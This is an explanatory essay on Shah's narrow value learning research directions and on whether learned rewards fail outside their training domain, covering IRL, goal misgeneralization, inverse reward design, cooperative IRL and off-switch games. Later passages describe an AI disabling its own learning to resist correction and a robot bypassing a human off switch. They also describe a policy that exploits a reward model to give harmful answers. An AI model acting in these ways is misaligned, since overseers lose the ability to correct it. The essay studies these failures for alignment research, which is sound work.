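# Rohin Shah's research directions for narrow value learning, and whether such learning fails beyond its training domain

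## Narrow value learning and Shah's research directions

Value learning is AI research that tries to get systems to work out what people want from data about them, since nobody can write all of it down as instructions. In January 2019 Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, published a list of research directions for narrow value learning. In this more modest form, a system learns to behave as people want in a limited domain, and nobody expects it to do so in entirely new circumstances. The list is part of *Value Learning*, a series of online essays on whether this kind of learning could help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

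### How a machine can learn what someone wants

Suppose a household robot clears the table after dinner for Alice. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and the robot is trained to maximize the total. Alice might award one point for every plate in the dishwasher. A policy is the rule by which an agent, human or AI, chooses its actions. Under Alice's reward function, the best policy may well be to throw the plates in, because breaking them loses no points. She can add a penalty for broken plates, then one for noise, but she will still have forgotten something.

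Alice could instead teach by example. She could record herself clearing the table, which is a demonstration, or watch two recordings of the robot and pick the one she prefers, which is a comparison. The robot can copy a demonstration move for move, which researchers call imitation learning or behavioural cloning, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer the reward function that best explains what Alice did. For example, if she carries the crystal glasses two at a time when she could manage six, a large penalty for breaking crystal would explain her behaviour, but a reward for speed alone would not.

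That inference needs some rule that links what Alice wants to what she does. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality: people pick better options more often, but not always. For two recordings A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that Alice picks A is

exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

where β measures how reliably she chooses. If A is worth one point more than B, she picks it about 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and about 95 percent of the time when β is 3. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula fits many other kinds of human behaviour, provided one can say which options the person had and what each option means for the robot's conduct. When Alice hits the off switch, for example, she prefers "the robot stops here" to "the robot carries on", and the robot can treat this as a comparison like any other.

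### The ambitious and the narrow kind

Ambitious value learning aims at a full account of what people value, good enough to judge any situation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasted it with narrow value learning in 2015, in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. At the ambitious extreme, the AI could keep pursuing Christiano's goals if he died tomorrow and, if humanity disappeared, could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. At the narrow extreme, it learns "the narrower subgoals and instrumental values I am pursuing", such as scheduling an appointment. Instrumental values are things, such as money and information, that a person wants because they help in getting other things.

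Shah's definition, in *What is narrow value learning?*, requires only the wanted behaviour in some domain and doesn't mention goals. A reader pointed out under the post that a robot that copies Alice therefore counts as a narrow value learner for Shah but apparently not for Christiano. Shah replied that he had overloaded the term on purpose and that both definitions point at the same thing, because a copier good enough to be useful would have to learn instrumental goals. That may be true, but the two definitions suggest different limits. Shah's covers a learner's behaviour only within its domain, while instrumental goals can apply outside it, since Alice will want money and information in many places where nobody has recorded her.

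Domains also vary in generality. A system that learns which food someone likes has a very specific domain, whereas one that learns a person's life goals and helps with them over decades has a very general one. If the domain includes all possible inputs, narrow value learning resembles ambitious value learning, as Shah conceded. A narrow value learner can also outperform its teacher if it learns from comparisons. Imitation limits the robot to roughly Alice's level, but she can often recognise good work that she could not do herself.

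IRL and copying can also lead to different behavior inside the training domain. A commenter under the same post gave the example of a person who does X half the time and Y half the time, where the machine can predict the details of X but not of Y. A system that copies the person does X half the time and does Y badly the other half, while an IRL system learns that X earns a decent reward and does only X.

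### Why Shah turned away from the ambitious kind

For Shah, the trouble with ambitious value learning starts with a result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper models a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns what the person wants into actions, with any biases and mistakes included. An observer sees only the actions. Even if the observer knows the person's entire policy, any reward function fits it, given a suitable planner. If Alice keeps her glasses intact, she may want them intact and plan well, want them smashed and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and simply act as she does.

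Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the silly ones, at least if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The "wants nothing" explanation is among the shortest available, since it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour itself, and the "wants them smashed" explanation is about as short as the sensible one, because it only flips two signs. Choosing the wrong explanation can lead to high regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best possible one, measured by the true reward. For any policy the machine adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. To avoid this, the designer has to add assumptions about how people err, and these cannot come from observation alone.

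Shah added that people have not yet formed criteria for situations nobody has encountered, so an ambitious learner may have nothing to find there. He also denied that an advanced AI is mathematically required to maximise one fixed measure of good outcomes. If he is right, designers can build systems that keep taking feedback instead of getting human values exactly right beforehand.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to some narrow learning. A robot that only copies Alice does not need to separate what she wants from her mistakes, but one that should do better than Alice has to decide which of her actions were mistakes. Shah thought it plausible that some workable assumption would let machines learn some values as well as people learn each other's.

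### The list of 2019

Shah did not claim that his list of research directions was complete, and he acknowledged that narrow value learning was already a huge field under other names. He still thought it deserved attention, because people concerned with the long term would focus on a neglected part of it. Much existing work improves an algorithm in one domain by building in knowledge of that domain, or assumes that someone has specified the relevant features by hand (such as "number of broken glasses") and the machine only has to learn their weights. He argued that neither approach would work for much more powerful systems. He sorted the problems into three groups.

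The most far-reaching group concerns how to turn narrow learners into an aligned system. Shah expected that if this worked, it would be through corrigibility, an AI's disposition to help its overseers and accept their correction, including shutdown. One problem is that a system that keeps updating its estimate of the reward and maximises the current estimate still behaves, at each moment, like a goal-directed agent. Designing the system to stay uncertain about the reward helps, but Shah doubted that this was enough. Another problem is that people do not know their own reward functions, though cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes they do. It models a person and a robot pursuing the same reward, which only the person knows. If people don't know their reward functions, the machine needs some way to avoid learning from a person's lapses while still learning from the rest of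 their behaviour. Permanent doubt would be one answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the ordinary principle that enough evidence justifies high confidence.

As far as Shah could tell, nobody outside the AI safety community worked on these questions. He was "slightly less optimistic" about this route than about training a system directly to be corrigible. In the comments, he explained that direct training might mean hard-coding a core of corrigible reasoning, or having the AI imitate a human overseer who has practised corrigible behaviour. In the narrow route, the AI learns the overseer's narrow values and optimises them, in the hope that this will make it helpful. He called the corrigibility this might produce indirect, because trying to help someone is not the same as optimising an estimate of what they want. He said it was far too early to be confident either way.

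Shah's research directions on human-AI interaction are closer to ordinary engineering. Every learning method relies on some assumption about what human feedback means, and Shah asked whether researchers could weaken these assumptions or at least make them realistic. Boltzmann rationality treats all human bias as noise. Inverse reward design assumes that a hand-written reward function is reliable only in the setting where its designer tested it. Work on COACH, a method for learning from live praise and criticism, found that people asked to give a reward signal instead critique the learner's current behaviour, so they may praise an action at first and stop once they expect it.

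The same group includes work on choosing what to ask. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, checks which features a person's demonstrations taught well and asks comparison questions about the rest. The form of the question matters too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can, in total, narrow the set of possible reward functions further than demonstrations can, because a demonstration is evidence only against alternatives with the same starting point, whereas a comparison can rank any two courses of action. But a single demonstration usually rules out more than a single comparison, as Jeon and colleagues illustrated, because the demonstrator implicitly rejects everything else they could have done.

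Shah also wanted researchers to train people to give better feedback. Overseers might learn to think through consequences and keep options open, so that the AI learns to do the same. Most work adapted machines to people, and he thought adapting people to machines would probably help too.

Shah's remaining group of directions is about finding and using preference information. Besides demonstrations, comparisons and rankings, a machine might learn from new sources, such as the state in which people leave the world or what they say, though Shah noted that natural language is notoriously hard to work with. He was "particularly excited" about handling sources that conflict, because the area looked unexplored and there was an easy way to begin, which was to detect the conflict, show it to the user and trust the answer. He added that this would not scale to superintelligent AI, where some contradictions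 in people's preferences would be too difficult for them to resolve correctly.

Shah was less hopeful about the last item, reward functions that transfer well to new environments, because learned functions in general extrapolate poorly. But he shared an intuition with "everyone else" that a reward function should take fewer bits to specify than a full policy and so be easier to infer. He had to qualify this intuition because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, no pair of planner and reward can be much shorter, in the strict sense of program length, than the policy it reproduces.

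### What an unbroken vase reveals

Shah and his co-authors worked on one of these directions in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019). In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The robot has never seen her move and sees only the room as it is now. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Most ways of crossing the room without regard for vases would have broken it, so she probably cares about it.

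The algorithm treats the room's present state as the result of Alice's past actions. For each candidate reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in exactly this state, assuming Alice is Boltzmann-rational, and it looks for the reward function that makes this state most likely. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the one Alice stated.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, one of them in two versions, and it behaved as intended in five of the six tests. Simpler safeguards did worse. A penalty on any change to the room protects the vase, but in a world with a toy train running on a track, it led the robot to break the train to stop it moving. In another world, the train needed a fresh battery, which Alice had not mentioned. The penalty on change and a penalty on making states unreachable both discouraged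 the robot from using up a battery, while the new method inferred from a missing battery and a running train that Alice wanted the train to run.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, because the vase's survival was then no evidence that she cared about it. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked into the vase, which was on its own route. Oddly, the robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider pasts in which she might have hit it.

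These results depend on two favourable conditions. The robot knows exactly how its world works, and the researchers wrote the relevant features by hand, a practice Shah criticises in his list. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) relaxed both conditions in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, using a learned representation of features and learned models that run human actions backwards. Their system reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state, which is still some way from working in a kitchen. Even there, a method that looks for traces of human effort would miss people's preference for oxygen in the air, because no one put it there.

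### When the sources disagree

The conflict problem arose immediately in the vase paper, because a reward inferred from the room tends to favour leaving things as they are, while an instruction asks for some change. The paper added the two together as a stopgap.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof addressed this problem in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021). Suppose Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say so to impress her friends, or she may mean it but find cake hard to resist. The standard method multiplies the probabilities that each source assigns to the candidate rewards. When both sources are confident and at least one is wrong, every candidate looks very improbable, and the result is likely to be useless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted the machine to fall back on a broader set of possible rewards in such cases.

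Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, combines two reward functions by mixing the behaviours they produce rather than averaging their values. It simulates what an agent would do under each reward, mixes the two sets of behaviour in a random proportion (say, 30 percent toast-seeking and 70 percent cake-seeking), and runs IRL on the mixture to find a single reward function that explains it. Repeating this with different random proportions produces a range of candidates. Acting on any candidate is guaranteed to do at least as well, by the true reward, as acting on the worse of the two original reward functions.

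In a toy cooking world, more caution meant less useful work. Both sources mildly favoured pasta, while one strongly favoured cake and the other toast. Cake and toast are both made from dough, which uses up the flour needed for pasta. Their main method makes dough because both strongly favoured foods need it. A more cautious variant allows that each source may be wrong about different foods, so it leaves the flour alone in case Alice wants pasta. None of the seven methods they compared had every property they wanted. They also didn't test asking Alice, the step Shah had thought easiest.

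Later work has mostly combined more kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models (reward functions learned from data) on six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, and averaged their outputs. The average matched the best single kind in one simulated walking task but did no better than the typical kind in another. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) inferred a single reward function jointly from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals. In a grid world with a cliff, this method reached 100 percent of the achievable score, compared with 55 percent for averaging. When they corrupted one source at a time, the system kept at least 90 percent of its performance with bad comparisons, ratings or stop signals, but only 38 to 50 percent with bad demonstrations.

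This is real progress on handling noise, but it helps less with Alice's cake. The feedback was simulated from one true reward, and joint inference assumes that such a reward exists and that only the signals are faulty. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) likewise treats disagreement as deviation from an ideal judge, and limits the total deviation of each source. *LEMUR* (2026) drops the single reward and learns a separate model for each teacher. When two teachers weighted a pair of objectives 90 to 10 and 10 to 90, it still achieved, for each teacher, over 90 percent of the reward that training on their true reward would have achieved. Two teachers who disagree may each be right about their own preferences, but Alice disagrees with herself, so someone still has to decide which of her conflicting preferences the robot should serve.

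More data sources may not even add much new information. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources together narrow the possible rewards further than either alone when each rules out rewards that the other allows. Within one fixed environment, however, most sources seem to leave much the same rewards possible, and the suggested remedy is to use data from several environments.

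According to the extrapolation objection, narrow learners fail, however well they combine their sources, once an AI's abilities extend beyond the domain its human data covered. Human guidance can fail because the data does not cover the new setting, because what people want has changed, or because people can no longer judge the AI's work.

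## A reward learned in one setting and used in another

Shah doubted that learned reward functions would transfer well to new environments, although he shared the intuition that a reward is simpler than a policy. If a robot copies Alice's movements around her own kitchen, those movements won't work in her parents' kitchen, where the dishwasher is on the other side. The reward "clean table, no broken glass" applies in both kitchens, and the robot can work out new movements from it. But this only helps if the robot has learned that reward, rather than a different one that also fits what Alice did at home.

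*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how this goes wrong. An assistant learns how Alice chooses flights from two past bookings, assuming that her reward is a weighted sum of the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Both times she took the only nonstop flight, which happened to be a night flight. Her true weights are −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for a night flight, but weights of +1, −5 and +2 explain both bookings just as well. With those weights, the assistant will favour expensive night flights when Alice has several nonstop flights to choose from.

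### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) formalised the extrapolation objection in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A reward model can be accurate on average over its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret, which they call an error-regret mismatch. This happens because optimisation changes which situations come up. Training on the learned reward moves the policy towards whatever the model scores highest, including anything rare in the data that the model badly overrates.

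In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri illustrated this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. That style rarely appears in the reward model's training data, so the model can score such answers highly with little effect on its average error. A chatbot trained to maximise the score may then learn to give harmful answers in that style.

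How accurate would the reward model have to be to rule this out? Let ε be its average error on the training data, as a fraction of the range of the true reward. Let γ be the discount, which means that a reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now, and let the return be the discounted total. Regret here runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues proved that regret stays below a permitted level L if

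ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × p × L

where p is the probability, in the training data, of the rarest combination of situation and action. Take a discount of 0.9, returns that range ten times as widely as rewards, a rarest case of one in a million and a permitted regret of 0.1. Then

ε < 0.1/1.414 × 10 × 0.000001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00000007

so the average error must stay below about 7 in 100 million. For comparison, a reward model that is perfect except in the rarest case, where it is off by a tenth of the range, has an average error of 10 in 100 million and already exceeds the limit. These are fairly generous numbers, too. With a discount of 0.9, returns cannot range more than ten times as widely as rewards, and a household robot will meet many situations rarer than one in a million.

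Beyond the limit, this guarantee no longer holds, though the policy may still succeed. A further result describes when failure is possible. Suppose the designers decide in advance to tolerate an average error of, say, 1 percent, and some bad policy only ever does things that make up less than 1 percent of the data. Then a reward model can meet the tolerance and still make the bad policy look best, by giving very high rewards to what that policy does and matching the true reward everywhere else. If there are 100 bad policies with no overlap in what they do, no choice of training data is safe, because they cannot all take up more than 1 percent of it.

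Chatbot developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Fluri and colleagues showed that the problem can persist despite this penalty if every prompt has a bad answer that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

These worst-case results concern the most harmful reward model that a given error allows, and they do not establish how likely training is to produce it. Deep learning often does much better than its worst case, as Fluri acknowledged. The theorems show that accuracy on the training data is not enough for a guarantee, but experiments are needed to measure how often learners fail in practice.

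### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also fail in a new setting when its reward function is correct. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Shah and colleagues produced this failure in a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gained a point for each apple. It lost a point when it ran into a monster, unless it was carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappeared.

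One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes. Monsters were almost always present for that long, so collecting shields was useful. The researchers then tested eight agents from each training length on 200-step episodes, running 100 episodes per agent. The 25-step agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when shields had no use. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen grids without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents.

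The reward function was right throughout, since it never gave points for shields. An agent that used it to make a new plan after the last monster disappeared would have gone for the apples. In that respect, the experiment supports the intuition that a reward function transfers to a new setting better than a policy does. But systems such as language models mostly run the policy they learned in training and do not make new plans from a reward function.

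Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the effect, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have studied more closely when it occurs and what form it takes.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much variety in training prevents goal misgeneralization. In one task, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner of most training mazes. Going to the corner therefore earns nearly as much reward as going to the cheese. Under standard training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was about the same in a task with keys and chests, but only 1 percent in a task where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

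They then replaced random drawing with an adversary that picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary picks more of those mazes. With this training, the corner task needed only 1 percent of mazes to separate the two goals. The strongest version, which could calculate the best achievable score in each maze, worked in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the goals. But when the adversary had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than random drawing in the task with keys and chests.

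The method also needs a reliable reward in the unusual mazes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted. That is reasonable to assume when the goal is to reach cheese, but for a narrow value learner it assumes away much of the problem, because nobody can calculate the robot's true regret in a situation about which Alice has given no guidance.

Researchers could also try to predict which wrong goal an agent will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most agents trained on one object first and then on another. Brown and Young then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects placed in the mazes, some with colours or shapes that no agent had met in training, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

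The agents' choices in these tests were fairly consistent, even though nothing in the training required sensible behaviour there. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and applied the Boltzmann formula to the scores. For 89.73 percent of held-out pairs, this correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and what an agent had learned to value in the first stage persisted after the second. A simple model with a few parameters could predict much of this from the training history alone. If something similar holds for larger systems, developers might be able to foresee some failures, though a general assistant is very different from an agent choosing between coloured shapes in a maze.

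Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model that would fail in a chosen way. They trained a small model on transcripts of two characters. One answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were labelled A and refused when they were labelled B, and the other did the opposite. The resulting model played each character about half the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A raised accuracy on those questions from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model kept the ability to answer, but training had selected the character that refuses questions labelled B.

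In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still did poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. The experiment shows that a model can improve on its training tasks while failing at others that are just as easy. Because the researchers planted this behaviour, the experiment is not evidence that it arises in ordinary training.

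### Treating a stated reward as evidence

One reply to the objection is that a machine should not take its reward function so literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, but only in the setting she had in mind. In its example, a designer also called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on dirt and grass, and it works. The robot then comes across lava, which she never thought of. Her reward function has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive in.

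Inverse reward design instead considers which true rewards would have made Alice's function a good choice for the training setting. The model is a version of Boltzmann rationality:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in the training setting)

The expectation is over the behaviour of a robot that follows the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. There was no lava in the training setting, so a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it fit her choice equally well, and the robot has to treat both as possible. In one of the paper's approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in the training setting if it followed the written reward, treats that behaviour as Alice's demonstrations, and runs IRL on it. The written reward then gives the robot no more information than a set of demonstrations from the training setting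 would.

Shah explained the idea with a boat race. In a well-known case, an AI playing a racing game drove its boat in circles to collect points and never won the race. Suppose that on the training course, maximising the score does lead to winning. Then "maximise the score" and "win the race" are about equally likely to be what the designer wants. On a course where they lead to different behaviour, the AI can notice the difference and either ask or do something good by both standards.

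Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the second option. Their robot plans cautiously by considering the worst of the plausible rewards. In simulated grid worlds, it avoided the lava even when the designer had not built a lava detector and the robot had to work from raw observations.

This answers part of the objection well, because the designer only has to get the reward right for settings she has tested. But the robot may avoid anything unfamiliar, including a safe wooden bridge. Shah and colleagues raised this problem in 2022. If the system acts only when all the candidate goals agree, it may be too conservative to be useful, and if it averages over them, its behavior depends heavily on the probability initially assigned to each one.

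Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, similarly argued that, in IRL, picking any one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations is too optimistic, while planning for the worst can be too cautious. They preferred an average and derived an explicit formula for it. They also found that a common starting assumption, that all rewards within fixed limits are equally likely, makes some behaviours more likely than others before the machine has seen any data.

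Averaging does not solve the lava problem, however. If the data has no bearing on lava, and the robot's initial assumptions make a bonus as likely as a penalty of the same size, then the average value of lava is zero, so the robot will cross it whenever that is the shortest way. Cautious planning avoids this accident, but the robot still needs data from elsewhere to learn the value of lava.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

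Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to collect the missing data efficiently. The learner has a fixed set of training environments and chooses which one the expert should demonstrate in next. The expert wants the same things in all of them, but actions have different consequences. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time.

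The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so learning the reward means learning the weights. Demonstrations in one environment may reveal only some combinations of the weights. If the cheese is always on the dish, for instance, they show how much the expert values the two together but not how much each contributes. Demonstrations in an environment that separates the cheese from the dish show how much each contributes.

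The learner first goes through the training environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should add the most information about whatever is still uncertain. Villin and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, the learned reward's shortfall in any environment, old or new, is at most roughly

A/N + B × g

where N is the total number of demonstrations. A depends on how many independent combinations of weights the training environments reveal between them, and B on how large the weights can be. The remaining quantity, g, measures how much the best behaviour in the new environment depends on combinations that no training environment reveals.

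More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second, which only a different set of training environments can reduce. This makes precise the part of the extrapolation objection that says a learner cannot discover something none of its training environments reveals, however much data it gets from them. When g is zero, though, the learner can do well in environments it has never seen.

The experiments used small artificial environments with 20 states and five actions. Villin and colleagues gave each learner 100 demonstrations and tested it on 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the largest shortfall, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The training environments in the "uniform" sets all differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the "arbitrary" sets some were close to each other and some were not.

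| Method | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses the environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Plain imitation, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

IRL from a single environment did worse than plain imitation in both columns. This counts against the intuition that a reward must transfer better than a policy because it is simpler. A reward inferred in one environment can contain arbitrary guesses about whatever could not be learned there, and an agent that plans with that reward in a new environment acts on those guesses.

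Most of the improvement in the uniform sets came from variety alone, since taking the environments in turn reduced the shortfall from 18.18 to 3.15. Variety also helped imitation there. Careful selection made a larger difference in the arbitrary sets. The figures for selection come from a version that skipped the initial round of all environments, although the proof relies on it. Including that round made the results slightly worse, at 2.93 and 13.63.

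In another experiment, with 100 random mazes, the learner did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The first learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that it was indifferent between all the squares it could reach.

A different approach uses data about the new environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) considered cases such as a car that learns from drivers on a test track and must then drive in a city, where it has data on how traffic behaves but no expert to follow. They showed that estimating the reward and the city policy together makes the policy less sensitive to certain errors in the reward than estimating them one after the other. Their guarantees still require the track data to cover the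 kinds of situations that the best city policy would encounter. Error-regret mismatch can occur when this kind of coverage is missing.

Villin and colleagues tested only a limited kind of novelty. The unseen environments had the same 20 states and five actions as the training environments, and only the consequences of the actions were new. Nothing in them corresponded to lava. The method also relies on known features and a linear reward, which Shah had ruled out for more powerful systems. Villin and colleagues suggested that a neural network could supply the features, with a linear reward on top. Those features would be learned functions, so Shah's doubt about extrapolation would apply to them too. Even with perfect features, the method relies on the expert wanting the same things in every environment.

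## An assistant that keeps updating its estimate of what people want

Guidance can also go out of date while the learner stays in the same setting. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on many of Shah's essays, gave the example of an AI that has learned he values US dollars. If the dollar lost its worth, Dai would stop wanting dollars because he couldn't buy things with them, but the AI might sell all his other possessions to get more. He asked how the AI would know that something had changed.

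"By default, it doesn't," Shah replied. He said someone has to work to keep the learner doing what the user wants, and he knew of no literature on this. He hoped the system could recognize when it needed new data, so that the user wouldn't have to predict the crash. Dai asked what the system would do if the user was asleep during the crash. Shah expected priorities to change slowly enough for the AI to carry on as before for a while, keeping options open where it was unsure. That seems right for most of what Alice wants, but currencies sometimes collapse quickly, and an AI that trades for her could lose a lot of money overnight.

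Dai also doubted that an AI could value resources in a new situation without a rough idea of what people would ultimately use them for. Shah agreed that the AI would need some such idea, for example that people don't want to die and would rather be happy than suffer. It would not need one precise enough to maximise. This makes narrow value learning somewhat more like ambitious value learning.

Shah's general remedy was continual feedback. He compared the problem to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. The programmer would have to predict the weather, every other car's movements and the friction of every stretch of road, and small errors would add up. A car with sensors only has to detect drift and correct it. For some motion tasks, control theory (the mathematics of such systems) can guarantee that a controller with feedback reaches its goal even if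 an adversary keeps pushing it off course, as long as the pushes are limited in strength. Without feedback, the adversary can usually find a push that defeats any given plan.

An ambitious value learner that has to get everything right in advance is like the car without sensors. A narrow learner can start out knowing less if it keeps collecting data about what people want. But the car's programmer knows where Los Angeles is, whereas people don't fully know what they want, as Shah pointed out. So their feedback can be wrong even when the AI interprets it correctly.

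### Why an AI might stop its own learning

The obvious way to build in feedback is to have the AI keep updating its estimate of the reward and maximise the current one. Shah found a flaw in this. Suppose the AI currently estimates that Alice wants dollars, and it predicts that her feedback next month will change the estimate and lead it to spend them. Spending them would be a loss under the current estimate, and the AI can prevent it by disabling the part of itself that learns from her.

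Reward uncertainty is a possible fix. The AI holds a probability distribution over reward functions and plans around what it may learn later. It has a reason to keep learning because further feedback helps it get more of the true reward, whichever one that is.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds cooperative IRL around the robot's uncertainty about what a person wants. Both pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. A robot that sees Alice make coffee every morning learns that Alice wants coffee, rather than starting to want coffee for itself.

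The game also gives Alice a reason to teach. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes she acts as if alone would conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary IRL treats a demonstration as the person's best attempt at the task, but in this example her best attempt would lead the robot to make the less valuable batch.

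### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to shutdown. A robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the person, or announce it and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to Alice with probability q and −10 otherwise, and that she makes the wrong decision with probability p. Acting at once is worth

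10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

If the robot defers, it gains 10 when the action is good and Alice allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake:

10q(1 − p) − 10(1 − q)p = 10q − 10p

When q = 0.6 and Alice never errs, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6, because she stops the action whenever it is bad. The robot does better by acting without asking once q exceeds 1 − p. That threshold is 0.9 if Alice errs a tenth of the time, but if she never errs it is 1, which q can't exceed however confident the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

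In their own model, people err more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring beats the best alternative by

σ² × s − |μ| × c

where s is the average rate at which the person's probability of approving rises with the action's true value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes deferring more attractive, as does a more discerning overseer. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then becomes less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

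The game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files on Alice's computer. Alice knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

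| Alice's system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, Alice's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The problem goes away if the AI can tell Alice everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues proved that two simpler fixes, giving the person more information or giving the AI less, can make the AI defer less. This matters for advanced systems, which may know a great deal that their overseers don't.

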